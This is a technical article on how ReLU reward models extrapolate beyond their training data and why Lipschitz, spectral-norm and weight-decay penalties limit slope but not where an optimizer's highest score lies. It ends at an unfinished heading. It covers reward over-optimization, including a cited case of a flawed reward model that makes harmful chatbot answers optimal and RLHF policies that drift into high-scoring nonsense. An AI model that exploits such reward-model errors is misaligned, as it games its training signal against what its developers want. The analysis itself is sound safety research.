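# Lipschitz, spectral-norm and gradient penalties on reward models: what they bound beyond the training data

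## Reward models and how ReLU networks extend them beyond the data

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another system, such as a chatbot's answer, a robot's movement or the shape of a wing. It stands in for the true reward, the quantity its designers actually want, because for most tasks nobody can write that quantity down as a formula, and asking people to judge every output costs too much. Designers instead train the network on a limited set of judgments, then let an optimizer search for outputs that score highly. The search can end far from anything the judges saw. Three common training methods (weight decay, spectral normalization and gradient penalties) limit how steeply a network's output can change as its input changes. Whether they also keep the highest-scoring outputs near the data depends on how the network behaves where it has no data. If the network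 is built from standard ReLU units, its score eventually follows a straight line as the input moves away from the data in any direction.

### From comparisons to a policy

The best-documented use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method by which developers tune language models to people's preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its final internal state, which gives one number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability of that choice:

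P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if the rejected one does. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the comparisons don't determine an absolute level. They also constrain the network only through the answers that judges compared. Lambert writes that most reward models have no regularization beyond the loss itself, though it is common to train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

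In the second stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the system that produces the outputs, to raise its average score. The reward model provides this score, replacing the game points or simulator feedback used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Most RLHF implementations subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. This penalty restrains the policy but does not change the reward model.

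The domain is the set of inputs the optimizer may choose from. The training support is the region that the training data cover. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction on a domain larger than the training support. The extrapolated reward is the score a reward model gives to inputs outside that support.

Low training error guarantees little about a reward model's scores beyond the training data. Lukas argues this in a post on the forum LessWrong summarizing an ICML 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and three other researchers. Suppose some policy is bad by the true reward, and everything it does has a total probability below ε in the training distribution. Then a reward model can have an average error of at most ε (as a fraction of the reward's range) and still make the bad policy optimal. It matches the true reward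 everywhere else and gives the bad policy's outputs a very high score. The post's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with every space replaced by a cat emoji, a style so rare in training that a wrong score for it adds almost nothing to the average error. This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, but not how likely training is to produce it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimization* as the regime in which more reward from the model means strictly less true reward. An imperfect reward model does not have to cause over-optimization. For example, a model that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

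### Why every ray ends in a straight line

The worst-case argument allows the reward model to be any function, but ReLU networks are a much narrower class. A ReLU network alternates linear layers, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a vector of offsets (biases), with the function max(0, z), applied to each number separately. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) describe the consequences of this structure in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

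Take an input x and note which hidden units are on (their value is positive and passes through) and which are off (they output zero). For that pattern, each max(0, z) amounts to multiplying by 1 or by 0, and the whole network collapses into a chain of linear steps. So as long as the pattern stays the same,

f(x) = p·x + q

for one fixed vector p and one fixed number q.

The inputs that share a pattern form a region. Those that switch on a given first-layer unit fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With the first layer's pattern fixed, the second layer's units are also linear functions of x, so each adds another half-space, and the same reasoning applies to later layers. In a network with N hidden units, each region is therefore an intersection of N half-spaces, which makes it convex. There are at most 2^N regions, one for each possible pattern, so their number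 is finite, though it can be enormous. Hein and colleagues note that networks with convolutions, skip connections and average or max pooling are also piecewise linear.

Start anywhere, at x₀, and walk in a fixed direction v of length 1, so that after distance t the position is x₀ + tv. A straight line meets a convex region in a single stretch, which means that a walker who leaves a region never re-enters it. With finitely many regions there can be only finitely many crossings. Beyond some distance T the walk stays in one region for good, and there

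f(x₀ + tv) = a + b(v)t,

with a = p·x₀ + q and b(v) = p·v for that last region's p and q. The number b(v) is the *outward slope* in direction v. Hein and colleagues prove the statement about regions for rays from the origin, and the same argument works from any starting point.

The outward slope b(v) does not depend on the starting point x₀. As t grows, the contributions of x₀ and the biases to f(x₀ + tv)/t shrink to zero, leaving the output at v of the same network with its biases removed. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute b(v) without any data. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) also proves that feedforward ReLU networks of any fixed depth approach a linear map that depends only on the direction.

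A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to see all of this:

f(x) = max(0, x) − ½·max(0, x − 2).

The function f is flat below 0, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 2, and rises with slope ½ above 2, so its outward slope is 0 to the left and ½ to the right. Deleting the bias of −2 and setting v = 1 gives the same right-hand slope, 1 − ½ = ½. If the training data covered the inputs from 0 to 3, the highest score in that range would be 2.5, while the score at 1,000 would be 501. If the true reward peaked at 4 and then collapsed, f would still keep rising. No label directly constrains the score at 1,000, and the slope there is a by-product of whichever weights fit the data between 0 and 3.

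The main theorem of the same paper does not carry over to reward models. It concerns classifiers, which have one output per class and convert those outputs into probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove that the probability of some class approaches 1 along almost every ray, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. This happens because the output with the largest outward slope exceeds the others by a gap that grows without limit. A reward model has only one output, so there is no such gap. Its outward slope may be positive, zero or negative, and the theorem does not determine which. The theorem also requires an unbounded domain, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

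### How soon the straight line begins

Counting regions proves that the distance T exists but doesn't show how large it is. If T were a million times the width of the training support, the straight line beyond it would matter little in practice. Xu and colleagues address this gap specifically in their Theorem 1, which gives a rate.

The theorem covers only two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. An infinitely wide network has no finite list of regions, so the counting argument does not apply. Along a direction v, the network's average slope between distances t and t + h from the origin converges to a constant as t grows. The slope comes within ε of that constant once t is of order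 1/ε, so doubling the distance roughly halves the bound on the deviation. The constants depend on the training data and the direction.

The proof uses the known result that, in this regime, training a network is equivalent to regression on a fixed, infinite set of features. Each feature switches on or off at a random hyperplane. The hyperplanes' offsets matter near the data, but they matter less farther out along v because they become small relative to the distance from the origin. The share of features whose on/off state still differs from its final one is proportional to an angle of about C/t, for some constant C, which produces the 1/t.

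Real networks are finite, and Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. The targets were simple curved functions (quadratics, cosines, square roots) and the sum of absolute values, in 1, 2 or 8 dimensions. The networks had 2 or 4 layers of 64 to 512 units, and each learned from 20,000 points in a cube or on a sphere around the origin. For every trained network the experimenters drew 5,000 random directions, found where each one left the training support, and recorded predictions from there out to ten times the support's range. Then they fitted a straight line to the predictions. In more than 96% of cases the fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. (The main text of the paper says "always"; the appendix has the 96%.)

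That is strong evidence that the networks become linear close to the training data, though the test is somewhat insensitive. A function that stayed flat for the first tenth of the measured range and then rose in a straight line would still have an R² of about 0.997. The networks could therefore bend once or twice just outside the data, but the results rule out their staying curved for long on these tasks. All of these networks were trained with a light weight decay of 10⁻⁵, which evidently did not prevent them from becoming linear.

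Linear extrapolation can be correct. Xu and colleagues prove that if the target is linear and the training support surrounds the origin in all directions, a two-layer network in the same idealized regime converges to the target everywhere as the data grow. In their experiments, the extrapolation error was small under those conditions and much larger when they fixed one input dimension in the training data or restricted some dimensions to one sign. These conditions are demanding for a reward model, because the true reward would have to keep rising or falling at a constant rate far outside the data, and the data would have to cover every direction in which an optimizer might move.

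Theorem 1 also assumes squared error on labelled values, while most reward models learn from the Bradley–Terry loss on reward differences, so the 1/t rate is unproven for them. An outward slope exists whatever the loss, because it follows from the architecture for any weights.

### Other activations, and networks that flatten out

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. The picture of regions describes what an architecture can represent, while the theorem of Xu and colleagues describes what gradient descent converges to. The two agree for ReLU networks, but neither extends automatically to other activation functions.

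Networks of tanh units, which level off at −1 and +1, extrapolate differently from ReLU networks. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* proves that they approach a constant along each direction. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) shows that for networks with one input, the distance to that constant shrinks exponentially, with either tanh or the similar sigmoid units. As the input grows, the first layer's units level off, so each layer above receives nearly constant inputs.

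A bounded score can still be misleading. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside this range, the sigmoid network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, both far above the highest target value in training, 9. The ReLU network's output continued at roughly its last slope.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind language models. The trained GELU network, with 64 hidden units, climbed on both sides, at about 5.5 per unit of distance to the right and 5.9 to the left. A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, but some units in the network grow to the right and others to the left, and fitting a symmetric target generally requires both kinds. Of 15 such networks of various widths, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had the worst fit among the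 networks of its width.

Some large networks do not diverge. Rocha and colleagues discuss a study by Kang and colleagues of networks with high-dimensional inputs. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions drifted towards the constant that best fits the training labels. Rocha and colleagues attribute this partly to outputs that are bounded by construction and partly to normalization layers, which transformers also contain. They restrict their own claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, which includes a plain ReLU reward model over a handful of design parameters or robot states.

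### Lipschitz constant and spectral norm

Two standard quantities measure steepness. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number L such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

In the two-unit example above, the inputs 0 and 1 have scores 0 and 1, a ratio of 1, while the inputs 2 and 10 have scores 2 and 6, a ratio of ½. No pair has a ratio above 1, so L = 1. For a piecewise linear function with one output, L is the steepest slope in any region.

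The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches (1, 0) by a factor of 3 and (0, 1) by a factor of 4. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 3 and 4, so its spectral norm is 4. This is also the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer that multiplies by this matrix. The spectral norm differs from the overall size of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5 in this example.

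The Lipschitz constant L directly limits the outward slope. Two points a distance s apart on the final stretch of a ray differ in score by |b(v)|·s, so |b(v)| cannot exceed L. In the example, the outward slope to the right is ½ and L is 1, because the function is steepest inside the data. L does not constrain the sign of b(v), which determines whether the score rises or falls farther out and therefore where the highest score lies.

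## What a bound on slope fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose a reward model fits its training labels exactly and has a slope bound, a guarantee that its Lipschitz constant is at most L. Together, these determine the exact range of scores the model could assign to any other input. The range is narrow near the training data and widens in proportion to the distance from it. The bound is much weaker at limiting where the highest score could lie, because it excludes only inputs close to low-scoring training examples.

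### The range of scores a bound allows

Call the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. Applying the Lipschitz inequality to a new input x and a training input x_i gives |f(x) − y_i| ≤ L·‖x − x_i‖, which is the same as

y_i − L·‖x − x_i‖ ≤ f(x) ≤ y_i + L·‖x − x_i‖.

So every training example sets a floor and a ceiling for the score at x, and both spread out at rate L as x moves away. All n pairs of limits hold at once, which leaves the highest floor and the lowest ceiling:

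max_i (y_i − L·‖x − x_i‖) ≤ f(x) ≤ min_i (y_i + L·‖x − x_i‖).

These two functions are called the McShane–Whitney envelopes, after the theorem that any function with Lipschitz constant K on part of a space can be extended to the whole space with the same K. *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) credits the theorem to McShane and to a footnote by Whitney.

The limits cannot be tighter, because the envelopes fit the data and obey the bound. Each ceiling has slope L, and taking the minimum of several such functions cannot produce a steeper slope. At a training input x_j, the ceiling from x_j equals y_j, and no other ceiling is lower if L is large enough to fit the data. *A Computationally-Efficient Closed-Form $C^{s,1}$-Extension Formula* (Kratsios and Zimmermann, 2026) gives a family of formulas that can also match derivatives, and the upper envelope is its simplest member. Sanjuan,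 Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) point out in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* that any weighted average of the two envelopes is also a valid fit. The score at x can therefore take every value between them.

Suppose a model with slope at most L = 1 exactly fits two training examples, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. Between them, its score must follow the line y = x, because it has to rise by 1 over a distance of 1. At x = 10, the first example allows scores from −10 to 10 and the second allows scores from 1 − 9 = −8 to 1 + 9 = 10, so the model's score can be anything from −8 to 10.

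Sanjuan and colleagues show that the uncertainty at any input x, measured as the gap between the envelopes, is at most 2L times the distance from x to the nearest training input. In the example this limit is 2 × 1 × 9 = 18, which equals the width of the range from −8 to 10. With L = 3, the range at x = 10 would run from −26 to 28.

If the slope is at most L, an input at distance r from the nearest training example can't score more than Lr above the best training label. With L = 1, for example, no input within 0.1 of a training example can score more than 0.1 above the best label. This rules out tall, narrow spikes close to the data, so the bound is a useful safeguard against an optimizer that can only make small changes to training examples.

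A bound on slope is a poor safeguard over a large domain because covering the domain takes too many examples. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, study how to find the maximum of an unknown function given only its Lipschitz constant L. In the worst case, the expected gap between the true maximum and the best of n observed values shrinks no faster than L·n^(−1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. At that rate, halving the gap in 10 dimensions takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many observations.

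The labels also set a minimum for L. Any exact fit has to be at least as steep as the steepest line between two training points:

L_min = max over pairs of |y_i − y_j| / ‖x_i − x_j‖.

In the two-point example, L_min is 1. Noise can make it far larger, because fitting labels of 0 and 1 at two inputs 0.01 apart requires L to be at least 100. Practical methods therefore usually allow some error on the labels to keep the slope smaller.

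### Where the highest score can lie

Two networks with one hidden unit each are enough to show that a slope bound does not fix the location of the maximum:

A(x) = ReLU(x)

B(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) means max(0, z). Both networks equal x everywhere between 0 and 1, so both fit the two examples, and both would fit any number of further examples with y = x in that interval. Both have Lipschitz constant 1. To the right of 1, however, A continues to climb while B stays at 1. On the domain from −10 to 10, A has its maximum at the edge, where it scores 10. B never exceeds 1, a score it first reaches at the training input x = 1. (It then stays level, so every input from 1 to 10 ties for the maximum, but gradient ascent that starts at the data has no reason to move.)

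The size of the weights does not distinguish the two networks either. In both, the weights into and out of the hidden unit have magnitude 1, so each layer's spectral norm is 1 and the sum of squared weights is 2. The gradient has magnitude 1 at every input between 0 and 1. A penalty computed from any of these quantities is the same for A and B. A penalty that included the biases would favor A, whose biases are zero, over B, whose biases are both 1.

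One more hidden unit gives a maximum at the data without a tie:

C(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(x − 1).

This network rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls at the same rate, reaching −8 at x = 10. It is the lower envelope for the two-point data. The upper envelope, |x|, is also a two-unit ReLU network. With more than one input, the cones in the envelopes are round rather than flat-sided, so a ReLU network can only approximate them.

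Malherbe and Vayatis prove that an input x can be the highest-scoring point of some L-Lipschitz fit exactly when the upper envelope at x is at least as high as the best training label. If the envelope at x is below that label, the training example with that label scores higher than x in every such fit. Otherwise, capping the envelope everywhere at its value at x gives a function that still fits every label, has slope at most L, and scores nowhere higher than at x.

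Rearranging the rule shows how little a bound excludes. With y_best for the highest label, an input cannot be the maximum only if, for some training example i,

‖x − x_i‖ < (y_best − y_i) / L.

The excluded inputs therefore form balls around the training examples. The balls are larger for examples with lower labels, and the example with the highest label has none. In the two-point example with L = 1, the only ball has radius 1 and is centered at 0. On the domain from −10 to 10, this excludes the inputs between −1 and 1, so the maximum could be anywhere in the remaining 90% of the domain.

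Lowering L enlarges the balls, but an exact fit requires L to be at least L_min. Even at L_min, the ball around x_i reaches no farther than the distance from x_i to the best training example. So no slope bound compatible with the labels can exclude an input that is farther from every training example than the two most distant training inputs are from each other. The inputs for which designers most need a guarantee are all outside the balls.

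### Tighter bounds shrink the scores

Designers can also set L below L_min and accept some error on the training labels. Suppose the labels are y = x for all inputs between 0 and 1, and the bound is 0.5. The fit with the smallest squared error is

f(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x.

It has the steepest slope the bound allows and passes through the middle of the data, scoring 0.25 too high at x = 0 and 0.25 too low at x = 1. If the network continues in a straight line, the score at x = 10 is 5.25 instead of 10. The highest score on the domain from −10 to 10 is still at x = 10. The same calculation for other bounds gives the following.

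| Slope bound | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 10 | Mean squared error on the data | Location of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | x = 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.021 | x = 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.068 | x = 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | everywhere |

The maximum score stays at the edge unless the slope bound is zero, in which case the model gives every input the same score and has learned only the average label.

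Multiplying a function by a positive constant c multiplies its Lipschitz constant by c and leaves the ranking of all inputs unchanged. Any reward model with a finite Lipschitz constant can therefore be rescaled to meet any positive bound while keeping its maximum in the same place. A slope bound restricts where the maximum can lie only if the model must also fit particular label values.

Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than numerical labels. Scaling all the scores down by the same factor preserves the winner of every comparison, so a model can order the data correctly under any positive bound, however small. A tighter bound does raise the loss, because the scores of a chosen and a rejected answer at distance 1 can differ by at most L. For a single such comparison, the loss is at least 0.31 with L = 1 and at least 0.47 with L = 0.5. Training can keep lowering the loss by widening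 the gap between the two scores until it reaches L, or indefinitely if there is no bound. Halving L in this case halves the gap without changing the ranking.

Designers may penalize the slope instead of capping it. Sanjuan and colleagues analyze a method that minimizes the average fitting error plus η times the Lipschitz constant of the fitted values, and find that the outcome depends on the error measure. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, any positive η makes the fit less steep than the exact one, unless the exact fit is flat. With absolute error, the fit can remain exact until η passes a threshold that depends on the data.

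In the two-point example, the fitted slope under the Huber loss in its quadratic range is 1 − 4η, or 0.8 for η = 0.05. Under absolute error, the slope is 1 for every η below 0.5 and 0 for every η above it. In both cases the penalty changes how steep the fitted line is but never turns a rising line into a falling one.

### The argument for a maximum at the boundary

The examples suggest a general argument about ReLU reward models. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) makes a closely related argument about Q-functions. A Q-function estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. In offline reinforcement learning, a network learns this function from a fixed log of past behavior, and an agent then looks for the action with the highest estimate. RLHF is similar because its optimizer also maximizes a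 score learned from limited data.

The paper argues that linear extrapolation leads to overestimates for actions outside the data whenever the trend at the edge of the data is upward. It adds that layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer to a standard mean and variance, bounds the Q-function's output without controlling it well enough out there. Replacing layer normalization with a slope bound, and the Q-function with a reward model, gives an argument with five premises:

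1. Far from the data, the network's score is linear along every ray.
2. In at least one direction v, the outward slope b(v) is positive.
3. The domain extends far enough in that direction for the line to rise above the best score near the data.
4. The optimizer gets there.
5. The slope bound limits the size of b(v) and does not restrict its sign.

If the first three premises hold, the highest score in the domain lies away from the data, usually on the boundary, because a linear function with a nonzero slope has no interior peak. On an unbounded domain, there is no highest score. If the fourth premise also holds, optimization leads away from the data, and the fifth explains why a slope bound does not prevent this.

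A bound can still move the problem farther from the data, though. If the score along the ray is a + b(v)t and the best score near the data is M, the line reaches M at distance (M − a)/b(v). With M = 1 and a = 0, that distance is 1 for a slope of 1 and 100 for a slope of 0.01. The distance doesn't increase if the bound lowers M in the same proportion as the slope, as in the fits where it shrinks all the scores together.

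Experiments on Q-functions show the expected pattern. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* trained Q-functions on datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, using only the logged actions. It then trained a policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value and measured the size of the policy's actions as a percentage of the maximum. The averages over five runs were as follows.

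| Dataset | Actions in the data | Highest-scoring actions | Highest-scoring actions with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 62% | 95% | 94% |
| pen-cloned | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse | 81% | 98% | 98% |

Each component of an action typically lies between −1 and 1, so the set of permitted actions is a box. A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and an action with 99% of the largest possible size is almost at a corner. Layer normalization bounds the Q-values but made practically no difference to where their maximum was. Because layer normalization does not bound the slope, this result supports the fifth premise only by analogy.

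Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, had earlier reported that the highest-scoring action "always shifts to the border of the action set" during training. They observed this as training converged to a steady state, and they called the cause of that steady state "elusive and still unknown". Their networks also used ReLU units, so linear extrapolation could explain the shift. However, their setting is less similar to a fixed reward model, because in Q-learning the network's own highest estimates become part of its next training targets. An overestimate at the border can therefore lead to further overestimates there.

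### Data that surround a peak

The second premise can fail. Suppose the training labels are 0, 1 and 0 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, fits them. Its outward slope is −1 on both sides, so its maximum is at 0, in the middle of the data.

The maximum stays at 0 because trained networks tend to continue the trend at the edge of the data, not because of the slope bound. With L = 1, another function could follow 1 − |x| up to x = 1 and then turn upward, reaching 9 at x = 10. Linear extrapolation helps here because the data end on a falling slope, but it would do harm if they ended on a rising one.

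For this protection to work, the data must show a decline in every direction the optimizer can take, which becomes harder with more dimensions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* notes that a rise along a single action dimension may be enough to select an unintended action. Suppose a model has learned the peak above in x, along with a slight dependence on a second, irrelevant input z, perhaps from noise in the labels:

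f(x, z) = 1 − |x| + 0.01z.

If the data cover z from 0 to 1, the last term changes the score by at most 0.01 there, too little to notice in the training error. If the domain extends to z = 1,000, the score peaks there at 11. A negative coefficient would cause the same problem at z = −1,000 if the domain extended that far. A linear trend that continues beyond the data on both sides raises the score in one direction unless its slope is zero.

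A slope bound doesn't prevent this kind of error because the unwanted slope is small. The Lipschitz constant of f is barely above 1, and nearly all of it comes from the legitimate dependence on x. A bound of 1.01 leaves the unwanted slope of 0.01 unchanged, and a bound low enough to reduce it directly would also flatten the peak in x.

Slopes leading away from the data can also be close to zero. *Adaptive $Q$-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this for Q-functions trained on expert behavior. Experts choose nearly the same good action in each situation, so the labels there are almost identical, and a three-layer network fitted to them was nearly flat over the whole range of actions. Actions near the boundary then score about the same as actions near the data, and tiny slopes left over from training determine which action scores highest.

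A more encouraging exception is that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, as Kang and colleagues observed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). For squared error, the constant is roughly the average label, which is below the best label unless all the labels are equal. A reward model that behaved this way in every direction would keep its highest scores near the data. But the drift is only a common tendency, and an optimizer can exploit a single direction in which the score rises instead.

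### Domains with edges

Hein and colleagues note that their technique for finding confident predictions far from the data can, in principle, still produce them for images. Images, like inputs in many domains, are bounded, which would seem to limit how far a linear function can rise.

A score with a bounded slope can still vary widely over a bounded domain. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, opposite corners of the box that contains all such images are √196,608 ≈ 443 apart. A linear score with slope 1 that depends equally strongly on every number is about 222 points higher at its best corner than at the center of the box, while changing a single number from 0 to 1 moves it by only about 0.002. A bounded domain does guarantee that a highest score exists, but whether the network's final straight stretch begins before the edge of the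 box depends on the network.

The argument applies least directly to text. A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an optimizer can't move along a ray through the set of possible answers. If the length is limited, the set is finite and some answer has the highest score. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only 10 tokens, nearly all of them unlike anything in the training data. A reward model for text can still have its maximum far from the data, though not because the score rises along a ray until it reaches a boundary.

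A search over discrete objects can also be made continuous. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) describes replacing each discrete choice in a design with logits, real numbers that determine the probabilities of the options, and then adjusting the logits by gradient ascent. Because logits have no upper or lower limit, the optimizer can again move along a ray without limit.

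### How far the optimizer travels

A maximum at the boundary matters only if the optimizer finds it. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) uses a simple search: start at the best design in the data and take T steps of gradient ascent, each equal to a fixed step size η times the gradient. A slope bound limits the gradient's length to L, so no step is longer than ηL and the whole search travels at most

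η × L × T.

A slope bound can keep gradient ascent near the data when the step size and number of steps are fixed. With step size η = 0.1 and T = 50 steps, a search starting at x = 1 ends at x = 6 on network A, which has slope 1, and at x = 3.5 on the fit with slope 0.5. The lower slope halves the distance traveled, although both models still score highest at x = 10.

The confinement depends on stopping early, and the designer chooses both η and T. Doubling the step size cancels the effect of halving the slope. Someone who tunes the step size to get a good increase in score will probably do this, since a flatter model seems to need larger steps.

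Some optimizers cancel the effect automatically. The search in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* uses Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. When the slope is constant, these two quantities have the same size, so each coordinate moves by about η per step, whatever the slope. With the same η and T as above, Adam would travel about 5 units on a slope of 1, 0.5 or 0.01. In d dimensions the distance can be about √d times greater, because every coordinate moves by the full η.

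A slope bound that only shrinks a reward model's scores by a constant factor does not change the result of optimizers that use only the ranking of candidates. For example, generating many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one gives the same result if every score is divided by 10. The same is true of evolutionary algorithms that select by rank, which keep the better candidates and vary them. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists evolutionary algorithms among the optimizers used on learned models.

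### When the boundary is the right answer

A maximum far from the data is harmful only if the true reward is low there. In some applications, designers want the optimizer to leave the data. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* reports that Design-Bench, a collection of offline design problems, uses only the worst-performing 40, 50 or 60% of the collected designs for training, depending on the task. An optimizer therefore has to leave the training data to find the best known designs.

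The same is possible in the Q-function experiments. Full force can be the best choice in a control task, so the size of the near-maximal actions alone doesn't show how good they were. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* also includes a small example in which the target is the distance from the center of a square, multiplied by a constant, and the training data cover only a disc in the middle. The paper describes the network's high values outside the disc as catastrophic overestimation. By the stated formula, however, the target is highest at the corners, so a maximum there would be in the right place even if the network's value was too high.

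There is more reason to expect harm in language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many reward functions can fit the same human feedback, even with unlimited data, and that language models often learn to produce nonsensical text when trained without a KL penalty. Nonsense that scores highly is a clear case of a reward model having a maximum where the true reward is low.

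A slope bound on the reward model does not help distinguish these cases because it doesn't limit how steep the true reward is. A wing's lift may increase steadily with its angle and then collapse within a few degrees, even if the model's slope is gentle. If a designer knew that the true reward also had a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the labels were accurate, the envelopes would apply to the true reward. In the two-point example with L = 1, the true reward at x = 10 would then lie between −8 and 10. Network A's choice of x = 10 could be the best input in the domain or much worse than either training example, whereas maximizing the lower envelope would select x = 1, where the true reward is known to be 1.

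## Weight decay

Weight decay limits slope indirectly by keeping the weights small, since a network with small weights can't be steep. For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, mathematicians have worked out exactly which functions fit the data with the smallest weights, including how those functions continue outside the data. If the training labels are rising at the edge of the data, these functions keep rising or level off there, but do not turn back down.

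### Two forms of the penalty

The basic form adds the sum of squared weights, S, to the training loss:

loss + (λ/2)·S.

The penalty's gradient for a single weight w is λw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η also multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Decoupled weight decay applies this multiplication directly, without adding a penalty to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the two forms are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent but not for Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by the size of its past gradients, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay, which shrinks all weights by the same factor. In the PyTorch implementation, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) follows, that factor is 1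 − ηλ per step.

Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling weight decay from the gradient update cut Adam's test error on image classification by up to 15% in relative terms. Standard benchmarks like theirs draw test images from the same source as the training images, so the result is evidence about accuracy near the training data.

### The slope bound

The bound on slope follows in three steps. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, and max(0, z) never stretches them, so the Lipschitz constant L of a network with D layers is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms:

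L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_D‖.

Next, the squared weights in a layer add up to the sum of its squared singular values, so the square of the spectral norm can't exceed this sum. If s_i is the sum of squared weights in layer i, then L² ≤ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D. Finally, a product of numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are all equal, which gives

L ≤ (S/D)^(D/2).

With three layers and squared weights that sum to S = 12, the bound on the slope is 4^1.5 = 8. The network 2·max(0, 2·max(0, 2x)), whose three weights are all 2, reaches this bound because its slope is 8 for positive x.

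Wide layers make the bound much looser. A 100×100 identity matrix does not stretch any vector, but it adds 100 to S. Even the product of spectral norms can be large after ordinary weight decay. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate. The one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, computed from a rescaled spectral norm. The one trained with an explicit cap on its singular values had a bound of 15.2. Neither the bound based on S nor the product of spectral norms applies to a standard transformer, because self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

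The strength λ also limits S. A network with all-zero weights gives every answer the same score, so its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 and its penalty is zero. If training with the basic penalty ends with a total of loss and penalty no higher than 0.69, then (λ/2)·S is at most 0.69, and S is at most 1.39/λ. For three layers, this gives L ≤ 9.9 with λ = 0.1 and L ≤ 314 with λ = 0.01.

None of this affects whether the score rises or falls as inputs move away from the training data. In a three-layer network without biases, shrinking every weight by 10% multiplies every score by 0.9³ = 0.729, so the highest-scoring input stays the same.

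### Which functions need the smallest weights

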